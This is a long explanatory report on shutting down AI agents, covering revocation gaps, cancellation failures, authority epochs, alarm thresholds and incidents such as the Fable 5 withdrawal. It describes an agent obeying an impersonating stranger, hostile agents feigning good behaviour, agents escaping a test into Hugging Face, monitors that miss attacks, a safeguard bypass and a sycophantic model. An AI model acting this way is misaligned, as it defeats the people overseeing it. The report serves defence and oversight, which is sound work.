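Outsiders can also attack the stop mechanism itself. The Triton malware targeted a plant's safety controllers. An attacker who controlled them could disable them, so that the plant would keep running through a dangerous fault, or could shut the plant down at will. Triton caused an accidental shutdown, but if it had quietly disabled the controllers instead, the staff might not have found out until they needed them.

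The purchasing agent's stop controls are also software, so if the agent's credentials can change them, anyone who takes over the agent can disable them. The hospital should put those controls under separate credentials and test them often.

An attacker may also want to trigger an immediate stop. In the illustrative figures, each needless stop costs the hospital $200,000. If a forged invoice is enough to trigger one, a criminal can do that damage without breaking into anything, and can repeat it until the staff begin to ignore the alarm. The criminal has much less to gain if the invoice only triggers an automatic freeze on payments to one unknown supplier. This favours a mild first step, whether or not the agent itself is hostile.

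Fallbacks are vulnerable to what computer security specialists call a protocol downgrade attack. When a browser connects to a website, the two must agree on a version of the encryption protocol, and they may accept an older version if the newer one fails. An attacker who can interfere with the connection makes the newer version seem to fail, then exploits known weaknesses in the older one. The usual remedies are to retire old versions and to have the website refuse a downgrade when both sides support a newer version.

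Someone could make a hospital's purchasing agent look faulty so that the hospital switches to an earlier model, which may be easier to fool. The best protection is to give the fallback fewer permissions than the agent it replaces. A script that can only reorder regular drugs from one wholesaler cannot pay a fraudster, however often he forces the hospital to use it. The hospital should also alert a person to every switch, because several in a week may mean that someone is causing them deliberately.

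### Stop commands from strangers

Some agents stop too readily. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 paper by Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent shut itself down because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. It also deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges.

An escalator can safely stop for anyone who presses its stop button, because that person has to be standing beside it and gains no control over anything else. A typed command to an AI system can come from anywhere. Orseau and Armstrong allowed for this by specifying that people should be able to interrupt an agent only in the ways its designers intended, for example with a digitally signed message.

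Strict identity checks could leave the engineer unable to stop the agent at 2 a.m. if she has lost the phone that generates her login codes. The hospital can avoid this by making the checks depend on what the command would do. Anyone on duty should be able to pause the agent, since a pause is easy to undo. Deleting files should need separate approval, and a stop command should never give its sender any new access. With these rules, the stranger in the case Perez describes could have done little more than interrupt the agent.

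The command should also go to the harness, which can check a signature. A model that receives the command as text has to judge whether the sender sounds like its owner. Perez points out that operators can stop the harness whatever the model writes, so this also helps with an unwilling agent.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right response to an incident depends on whether it is adversarial or accidental. His framework covers only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how AI systems interact or how much people have come to depend on them. For example, many agents may react to one another faster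 than anyone can follow.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and that operators can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. The runaway process ends once the breakers have separated the systems. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. For adversaries, he recommends escalating measures. Authorities would start by monitoring the system more closely and isolating it, then shut down networks and computing centres, and finally power supplies. More senior officials would have to authorise each step, and would keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

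Gruetzemacher's scheme uses steps even though a hostile system can exploit delay. Each step widens the area that people shut down, and each can be abrupt. Isolating a suspect system, for example, might take seconds. Officials hold back the later steps because those could do enormous harm. He expects that shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale would affect billions of people, and he suggests using each class of measure only against incidents that do roughly as much damage as the measure would. The gaps between steps are still a risk, because he expects a sophisticated adversary to prepare countermeasures.

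Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to recognise which kind of incident is under way. The hospital's engineer has the same problem on a much smaller scale, as she can't tell whether the cause is a forged email, a malfunction or a shortage at the wholesaler. She can still take the first step, because blocking payments to new suppliers at minute zero makes sense in all three cases.

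The distinction between an accident and a hostile agent matters more when the engineer decides whether to restore the permission. After an accident, she can restore it once someone has found and fixed the cause. If the agent may be hostile, an hour of good behaviour under restriction is weak evidence that it is safe, because a hostile agent has reason to behave well until the restriction ends. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. The engineer should therefore keep the payments blocked until someone has independently confirmed that the supplier is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the agent, even if that means paying a few honest suppliers late.

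## Whether a cut takes effect everywhere

Blocking payments at minute zero protects the hospital only if the bank stops accepting them then. An immediate stop and a staged wind-down both rely on commands taking effect when someone gives them. But each command has to reach several programs, some of which belong to other companies. Any of them may keep accepting the agent's requests after the engineer's screen shows that she has revoked its access.

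### What keeps running after a stop

Suppose the engineer presses stop at 2:05. The harness stops calling the model, so the model's output ends almost at once. Other activity may continue:

- The agent's access token, a temporary credential that it presents with each request, may still work for any program that has a copy.
- Orders waiting in a queue go out when their turn comes, because the program that sends them treats them as approved.
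- A task that the agent scheduled for 4:00 starts at 4:00.
- A second agent, which the purchasing agent asked to book deliveries, goes on booking them.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the signals that operators might take as proof of a stop and finds that none is enough. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that one service accepted the request or tried to act on it. When a process exits, one program has ended, but it may have left jobs running on other computers. Revoking a token disables that token, but the agent may already have used it to obtain another or to start a job that never checks the token again. The engineer could see all three signals at 2:06 and still find an unwanted delivery in the loading bay at eight.

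### How long a token outlives its revocation

Agents often use a long-lived credential, which may work for months, to obtain short-lived access tokens. The internet standard for such tokens recommends that they last an hour or less. If the engineer revokes only the long-lived credential, the agent can't get new access tokens, but the ones it already has may work until they expire.

Many services validate a token by checking the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time it carries, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it doesn't detect whether the token has been revoked.

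If tokens last *L* minutes and the engineer acts at a random moment, a token has *L*/2 minutes left on average. If an agent and its helpers hold *n* tokens issued at unrelated times, the last to expire has *nL*/(*n* + 1) minutes left on average. With one-hour tokens, that is 30 minutes for one token and 54 minutes for nine.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the wait, but if the issuer went down for longer than a token lasts, every agent that relied on it would stop. Alternatively, the issuer can publish a revocation list, which services download at intervals. A service that downloads the list every ten minutes may accept a token for up to ten minutes after it is cancelled.

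Services can also check centrally, before every action, whether an agent has been revoked. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a kill switch that works this way, so a revocation applies to the agent's next action. Every request has to wait for the check, so the check must be quick. The paper adds that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. Designers must also decide what a service does when it can't reach the central check. If it allows actions anyway, a revoked agent can keep working during a network fault, but if it refuses them, the fault stops every agent.

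Unlike all these messages and lists, an expiry time can take effect at a checkpoint that is cut off from the network, because the checkpoint can compare it with its own clock. No protocol can deliver a revocation to such a checkpoint, as Liu, Yu and Zhang point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

The kill switch sold by Okta, a company that manages logins and credentials for other firms, shows how many parts a cut can have. In mid-2026 Okta's support documentation described a manual procedure in which an administrator disables three things:

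1. the AI agent's record
2. the application linked to it
3. the authorization server, which issues its tokens.

The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. A complete cut therefore takes at least four actions. Disabling the server also affects any other agents that get their tokens from it. Nothing triggered the switch automatically, and Okta told customers who needed a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff.

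An on-call engineer could easily complete the first step, take a phone call, and believe she had stopped the agent. The hospital should put all four actions into one command and have it report any that fail.

### Asking a program to finish

Operators commonly stop ordinary software in two steps, as in a category 1 stop. They ask the program to finish, and if it is still running after a grace period, the operating system ends it by force. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across groups of servers, allows 30 seconds by default. A well-written program uses the time to stop accepting work, complete or cancel what it has started, and save a record.

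A program given 30 seconds to shut down can keep doing damage during that time, and it may not respond to the request at all. Forcing it to stop erases whatever it had in memory, perhaps including the wholesaler's confirmation of the last order.

The hospital can avoid much of this choice by separating the model from the harness. The engineer can cut off the model immediately and give the grace period only to the harness, which can record the state of each order without calling the model. She also has to set Kubernetes to run no copies of the agent, because if she only kills the running copy, Kubernetes will normally start another.

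Neither step reliably interrupts a tool that is already at work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents by cancelling runs while a tool was working. In all six, in at least one configuration, the tool's action still took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Five could not interrupt a tool running on a separate thread, which runs independently of the main program. Three of those five stopped cleanly when the same tool ran in the main program. The sixth, LangGraph.js, failed even with tools running in the main program.

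Time limits gave more varied results. In some frameworks a tool's action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the overdue work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids the problem for one class of tool by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. Developers could therefore prevent some of these failures, but if a framework rejects an unsafe setup, they have to find another way to build the tool.

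Khan also tested Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs going through crashes. A job that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, but the same job without progress reports completed its action after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. This is a reason for the hospital to make every purchasing tool check for a stop just before it sends an order. The tests used the smallest programs that could show each fault, so they establish that cancellations can fail, but not how often they fail in working systems.

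### Work in other hands

Delegated work is harder to stop because it may be running under another agent's name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unsupervised. It recommends passing the stop signal from parent to child, which operators can do only if they have a record of which agent launched which.

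Passing the signal to everything below can stop work that others need. Zhu and Wang give an example close to the hospital's case. Suppose the purchasing agent shares the delivery-booking agent with the hospital's laboratory. Before 2:05, the purchasing agent reserved a delivery and left a message in a queue asking the booking agent to confirm it. The engineer cancels the purchasing agent's task, revokes its token and sees its program exit, but the booking agent still reads the message and confirms the delivery. If she had stopped the booking agent too, the laboratory would have lost its own deliveries.

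The proposed solution is to label each piece of work with the authority it depends on. The hospital would first stop issuing new permissions under the purchasing agent's authority. Each service that can act on the agent's behalf would then start blocking work that relies on that authority, and account for everything it had already accepted. The booking agent could continue with a job only if it had separate, current permission for that job. The services would start blocking at slightly different times, so the stop would not take effect everywhere at once.

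Zhu and Wang's tests involved no real outside companies. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the central authority. The runs that also had a barrier blocked it. If a service offers no way to inspect its pending work, block it or wait for it to expire, their method reports the result as indeterminate rather than treating silence as success.

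Several organisations may also have to act. Perez observes that the developer, the company using the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. The developer of the hospital's model can stop the model's output, but not the orders already in the hospital's queue. The hospital can empty the queue, but it can't withdraw an order that has reached the wholesaler's computer. The fastest way to stop that order may be to phone the wholesaler's night desk.

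### Coordinated shutdown

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out what a shutdown must cover when an agent has started work elsewhere. Lu writes about AI testing environments, but the requirements apply equally to a hospital. Operators must keep a record that the agents can't alter, listing everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules and the permissions that work uses. When operators order a stop, a shutdown controller uses the record to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It must also deal with saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work.

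A separate verifier then looks for running programs, pending tasks and access that still works. In an emergency, this check comes after the stop so as not to delay it. Restarting requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved material the agent will reuse.

Stopping an agent can even start new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The hospital's IT staff may, for good reasons, have set up a standby copy of the purchasing agent that takes over whenever the main one stops sending its signal. If the engineer stops the main agent before disabling the standby, she starts a fresh copy of the model she is worried about. Even an immediate stop therefore needs its steps in the right order, although a script could finish them in a second or two.

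Lu also says that if the service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. This suits a hospital with a tested script, but following the rule strictly would keep a dangerous agent running while staff looked for a replacement. The hospital should decide beforehand how long it would wait.

The method depends heavily on the record. If the record is incomplete, the operators may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

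### Giving authority a version number

Queued orders remain awkward even with good records. An order approved at 1:58 looks valid to the program that sends it at 2:20, although the agent lost its authority in between. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes attaching a version number, called an epoch, to the agent's authority. The scheme works as follows:

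1. The system works out what the agent may do now, based on current evidence about its safety and within a ceiling that its owner has set.
2. When the evidence or the conditions change, the system works this out again. If the agent's authority has changed, the epoch goes up by one.
3. Each approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it.
4. A checkpoint compares that number with the current epoch just before the action takes effect, and refuses the action if they differ.
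5. If the rules allow another attempt, the action goes through the whole approval process again under the new authority.

In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. While the order is queued, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the epoch advances to 42. A program that relied on the earlier approval would still send the order, but the checkpoint rejects it because it was approved under epoch 41.

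Nobody had to find or recall the order. This would help the engineer at 2:05, because changing one number would block every queued order that had to pass a checkpoint, including those she didn't know about.

Shajari tested the scheme in an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's safety evidence. The system cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000, removed its permission to trade live, and advanced the epoch from 1 to 2. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the agent's authority under epoch 3. In another test, an action approved under epoch 1 reached the checkpoint during epoch 2, and the checkpoint refused it before it reached the broker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch.

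The refusal test presented the outdated approval directly to the checkpoint, without a queue. It did not cover the time between the checkpoint's last check of the epoch and a real broker's acceptance of the order. If the epoch changes during that time, the order still goes through. To close the gap, the broker could check the epoch itself, or the comparison and the trade could happen as one indivisible transaction. Shajari describes both options but tested neither. A hospital is unlikely to persuade its wholesaler to check epochs, so a few outdated orders could still go through.

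The scheme suits an immediate stop better than a staged wind-down. One epoch covers everything an agent may do, so narrowing any part of its authority blocks all its waiting actions. If the engineer removed only the permission to pay new suppliers, the checkpoint would also refuse a queued order for paracetamol from the regular wholesaler until the system approved it again. Shajari suggests separate epochs for different tasks or resources as a possible extension.

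### Knowing when the stop is complete

A "revoked" message can refer to several different events. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, numbered C0 to C5.

| Stage | What has happened | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The identity service marks the agent as revoked |
| C1 | The message is waiting to go out | The identity service queues a notice |
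| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged it | The hospital's security server replies "received" |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it | The security server saves the notice |
| C4 | Every checkpoint is enforcing it | The ordering and payment systems refuse the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden action takes effect during a set period | No order or payment by the agent goes through |

Their main experiment shows how far apart C3 and C4 can be. They set up eight checkpoints, with two receivers passing revocations to four each, and tried 225 calls that would change files or a database. When everything worked, the checkpoints refused every call after a revocation. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its four checkpoints. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its checkpoints let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call made its change. This happened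 in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate sets of machines. When the researchers restored the link, the checkpoints refused the calls again.

The proportion that got through, almost exactly half, reflects how the calls were divided between the two receivers, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults occur in practice. But the experiment shows that an acknowledgement can't prove that a stop has taken effect, however reliable the receiver that sends it.

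The same gap appeared with a live agent that could choose its next move. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the checkpoints blocked them all. When one link was broken, the agent had received no instruction to stop, so it didn't need to evade anything to continue. It made 344 calls in another 20 runs, which led to 145 changes.

Liu and colleagues also compared rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight test cases in which only one revocation was complete. A rule that looked for a stored message declared all eight complete. A rule that required confirmation from every checkpoint declared six complete. Only the rule that also checked for effects accepted just the complete one. That rule covers only the checkpoints, calls and period that the operators listed beforehand, so the agent could still act through a checkpoint they forgot.

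### Time from command to last effect

The most useful single measurement is the time from the command to the last effect the agent causes. For each route *j* by which the agent can act, let *d_j* be the time from the command until the service on that route refuses new requests, and let *q_j* be the longest time an accepted request can take to have its effect. The time to the last effect is at most the largest value of *d_j* + *q_j* across all routes.

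Suppose the hospital's harness stops in one second, but a tool that is already running may need another ten. The order queue takes 20 minutes to empty, and another program holds a copy of an access token that works for 60 minutes. The stop could then take about an hour to complete. Making the harness ten times faster would hardly change that, but being able to revoke the token would cut it to about 20 minutes.

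This can shrink the difference between the two approaches. If an immediate stop and the hospital's staged plan both revoke the old token at 2:05 and the ordering system ignores the revocation, the program holding the copy can keep ordering until 3:05 under either plan. The plans then differ only in what they allow through the harness, where the immediate stop ends the agent's ordering 85 minutes sooner.

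The hospital should therefore rehearse both on the same test copy of its systems, with the same orders in progress, and record:

- the time from the command to the last effect, separately for payments, orders and messages
- how many effects came after the command, and how much they cost
- how many checkpoints confirmed that they were refusing the agent, and how many never answered
- how many legitimate orders the stop lost or duplicated.

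The first two figures should come from the simulated bank's and wholesaler's records, because the agent's own log may stop when the agent is shut down. Testers need to keep monitoring until the last token has expired and the last scheduled task has come due. They should report the slowest result as well as the average, since one payment that goes through 40 minutes late could cost more than all the others.

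Each stage of a wind-down should also last at least as long as the measured time for its change to reach every checkpoint. The hospital's plan introduces a spending cap at 2:10 and requires approvals from 2:20. If the cap takes 15 minutes to reach every checkpoint, the approval stage begins while some orders are still going out uncapped. The engineer should either wait for the checkpoints to confirm each step before starting the next or choose steps that the checkpoints can enforce faster.

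## How much evidence each step needs, and who may order it

The hospital's engineer knows from rehearsals how long each step takes to work, but not whether tonight's alert justifies it. At 2 a.m. she sees an unfamiliar supplier and a large draft order, with no proof that anything is wrong. The money may be gone by the time she has proof, but if she stops the agent over every odd order, the pharmacy can't rely on it. How sure she needs to be before acting depends on which step she is considering.

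### What a step costs and what it prevents

Suppose a step costs *c* whether or not the alarm is true, and would prevent a loss of *L* if it is. If the alarm has a probability *p* of being true, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The step is therefore worth taking when

*p* > *c*/*L*

Requiring a person to approve each order might cost $5,000 in staff time and delays, and prevent $500,000 of losses if something is wrong. Dividing the cost by the losses prevented gives 1%, so the engineer should require approvals if she thinks the chance that something is wrong is higher than that. A full stop that costs $200,000 and would prevent $700,000 of losses needs a probability of about 29%. If she puts the chance at 10%, she should require approvals and leave the agent running. This rule is a simpler version of the break-even model for a hostile agent, in which the alternative is doing nothing instead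 of a wind-down.

*L* includes only what a step would prevent beyond the steps already in force. If approvals are in place and would prevent $500,000 of the $700,000 loss, a full stop would save only the other $200,000, which is also what it costs. She would then gain nothing by stopping the agent, even if she were certain. But if a tired pharmacist approves half of the bad orders, the stop would save $450,000 and become worthwhile once she is about 44% confident.

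The engineer can also wait for better evidence. Suppose the bank can tell her in ten minutes whether the new supplier is a fraud, and a hostile agent would do *h* dollars of harm in that time. Stopping now costs *c*. Waiting, and stopping only if the bank confirms the fraud, costs *p*(*c* + *h*) on average. With *p* at 30% and *c* at $200,000, waiting is cheaper if *h* is below about $467,000. In the earlier illustration, a hostile agent could do $600,000 of harm in ten minutes while it could pay new suppliers, but only $100,000 once it was limited to approved suppliers. So the engineer can phone the bank first if she has already frozen payments to new suppliers, but otherwise she should stop the agent before phoning.

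### False alarms and missed ones

Most alarms about rare events are false, even with a good monitor. Suppose the agent goes wrong on one night in 1,000, and the monitor raises the alarm on 95% of those nights but also on 2% of the other nights. The hospital would get about eight alarms a year, and about one in 22 would be real.

That chance, roughly 4.5%, is high enough to justify requiring approvals but far too low to justify a full stop. Requiring approvals after every alarm would cost about $38,000 a year and prevent about $170,000 in losses. Stopping the agent after every alarm would cost about $1.5 million and prevent about $240,000.

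A second monitor with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both raised the alarm, the chance of a real problem would rise to about 69%, which is enough to justify a full stop. But two monitors that read the same stock records will often make the same mistake, so the hospital shouldn't count on the full improvement.

False alarms also make people less attentive. After twenty of them, an engineer will expect the next one to be false, and the habit is hard to break because she will usually be right. Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the 97 warning emails they received. The hospital could let the harness take the least disruptive step by itself and page the engineer only when the evidence comes close to justifying a more disruptive one.

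Anthropic deliberately accepts many false alarms from the classifiers on Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some cybersecurity requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A false alarm does little harm because a weaker model answers instead, while a harmful request that the classifiers miss might help somebody attack a bank. Anthropic still expected the blocks to frustrate users.

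A monitor that misses a real problem can mislead as much as one that raises a false alarm. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is hostile, and her monitor misses half of hostile agents. If the monitor raises no alarm, she should lower her estimate only to about 5%, which is still high enough to justify the less disruptive steps.

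### Two reversals at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. According to OpenAI, its numerical tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and it released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

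By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and did this over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. It was sensible to start with the quick partial measure and then use the working fallback.

The more serious mistake was deciding to release the update despite a few testers' unease. Holding it back would probably have meant only a short delay, so their unease should have been enough reason to do so. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and committed to blocking future launches over such warnings, even when it couldn't measure the problem precisely.

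On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users who had built their work around the old model or grown attached to its manner objected loudly. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. Developers had access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface throughout. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

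The August removal is useful evidence about *c*. OpenAI had plenty of data on how people used its models and a newer model ready to take over, yet it badly underestimated how much an abrupt removal would harm them. Because the removal was a product decision, it doesn't help estimate the chance of danger or the loss from it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. According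 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., so the shutdown took between four and five hours.

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. Customers had no notice, and CEPA, a think tank, points out that there was no transition period and that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend computer systems.

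The evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

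Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model still on sale. *L* would then be small even if the bypass worked perfectly. But the comparison covers only the material in Amazon's report. The government may have feared that the same bypass would unlock something worse, and nobody could rule that out on 12 June.

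The disruption was easier to see. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. After Fable had been unavailable for 15 days, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called the blackout unprecedented and deeply jarring for developers. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which must have reduced the disruption.

Access came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, though at first many subscribers could use only part of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

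The dispute therefore ended with a narrow restriction on one kind of request, which favours staging. Training that classifier took time, but a cruder filter that sent most security work to an older model might have been ready much sooner. It would have inconvenienced some programmers instead of cutting off everyone. But it would have needed Anthropic's agreement, and by Sacks's account the company had declined to act when asked.

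Anthropic has since proposed scoring such findings by how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The first two scores help estimate *L*, and the other two help estimate how soon the loss might come. Anthropic drafted the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell AI models, so outsiders may want a say in setting the thresholds.

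### Hugging Face and the 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security staff and their own software agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face had needed to identify the intruder before acting, the attack could have continued for those four days.

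OpenAI then changed how it responds to alarms. An AI monitor reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false or pause the activity. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI designed the new system knowing what had happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how it would handle a different attack.

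When responders can't tell whether an alarm is real, OpenAI's rule requires them to stop the system unless they find a reason to let it continue. Responders elsewhere usually need a reason to stop a system, so an ambiguous alarm leaves it running. OpenAI's rule makes sense where a pause costs little, as it usually does in a company's own tests. If pausing a test costs $2,000 and could prevent a $2 million break-in, a 0.1% chance of a real attack is enough to justify the pause.

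Some systems can do serious harm in half an hour. Knight Capital's router would have lost about $300 million in that time, and the hospital's purchasing agent could do $1.8 million of harm if it could still pay new suppliers. The hospital could adopt the rule only if the alarm automatically froze those payments, so that the agent was already restricted during the 30 minutes. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

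### What 1,213 incidents show

These four cases are famous because they were unusual. Perez's incident study gives a broader picture. It covers 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

In 972 of the cases (80%), nobody stopped the system. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a robot after it had knocked over a child did not qualify. Of the 241 stops, private organisations such as developers made 76, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, made up the remaining 32.

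In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't, like the passers-by who never pressed the escalator button at Davis station. A lower threshold for acting might have helped in those cases. It would have made no difference in the other 632, where a stop was possible in principle but something it needed was missing, and what was missing depended on the harm.

| Type of harm | Nobody had the legal or institutional authority | Nobody had built the technical means |
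|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For agents, Perez found 30 cases that lacked the technical means and only five that lacked authority. But of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots, and six software agents like the one at the hospital. Six cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about software agents.

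The data have other limits. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped a system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and reclassified five. He also counted deepfakes and similar material as a gap in the law, because he thought the main things missing were a legal duty and a cross-border remedy. A reader who blamed the lack of reliable filters would count many of those cases as technical instead.

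The database can't show how readily people should stop AI systems, because it mostly records harm. If an engineer shuts down an agent and nothing bad happens, nobody is likely to report it, whether she prevented a disaster or reacted to a false alarm about a genuine supplier. The 80% figure therefore leaves out most successful early stops and nearly all needless ones. To learn whether their thresholds for stopping are too high or too low, companies would have to record every alarm, how they responded and what turned out to be true.

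### What the law requires

Seven instruments in Perez's survey contain binding requirements about stopping, but only three deal with a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on digital services, and Vietnam's AI law. The others, from China, Korea and California, mostly let someone suspend a service or withdraw a licence to use it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar. The organisation using the system assigns the people who oversee it, and no public authority can press the button or order them to. The article sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI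 built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The hospital's purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk in either category.

Another article requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it may present a risk, even if they have followed the instructions. The threshold is low as written, but, as Perez notes, the organisation itself decides whether it has been met, and the Act gives it no independent way to find the risk. Korea's older law doesn't depend on the company's judgement. The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies can act and none is in charge.

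These laws rarely mention the cost of stopping. Perez found only two proposals that take it into account, both American: the AI Kill Switch Act and California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A law that only requires people to stop a dangerous system leaves out *c*, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between keeping a risky agent and running out of drugs.

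### Who should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The candidates to operate a kill switch are the organisation using the system, the company that developed the model, and the government, and each has an obvious weakness.

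The hospital's engineer can see what the purchasing agent is doing and who depends on it, but she can stop only her own hospital's copy. The developer can see patterns across thousands of customers and stop the model for all of them, but it loses money whenever it does. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs.

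Developers sometimes act on weak evidence when the step causes little disruption. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Companies promise much less for models that customers already use. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal with delaying development or release, and that none commits the company to being able to stop a running model.

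People who want governments to hold the power have a strong case, since somebody has to act when a company won't. Even some critics of the June order accept this. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the White House needs to be able to demand a model's withdrawal and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. But he considers the evidence feeble, and says the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to fix some code.

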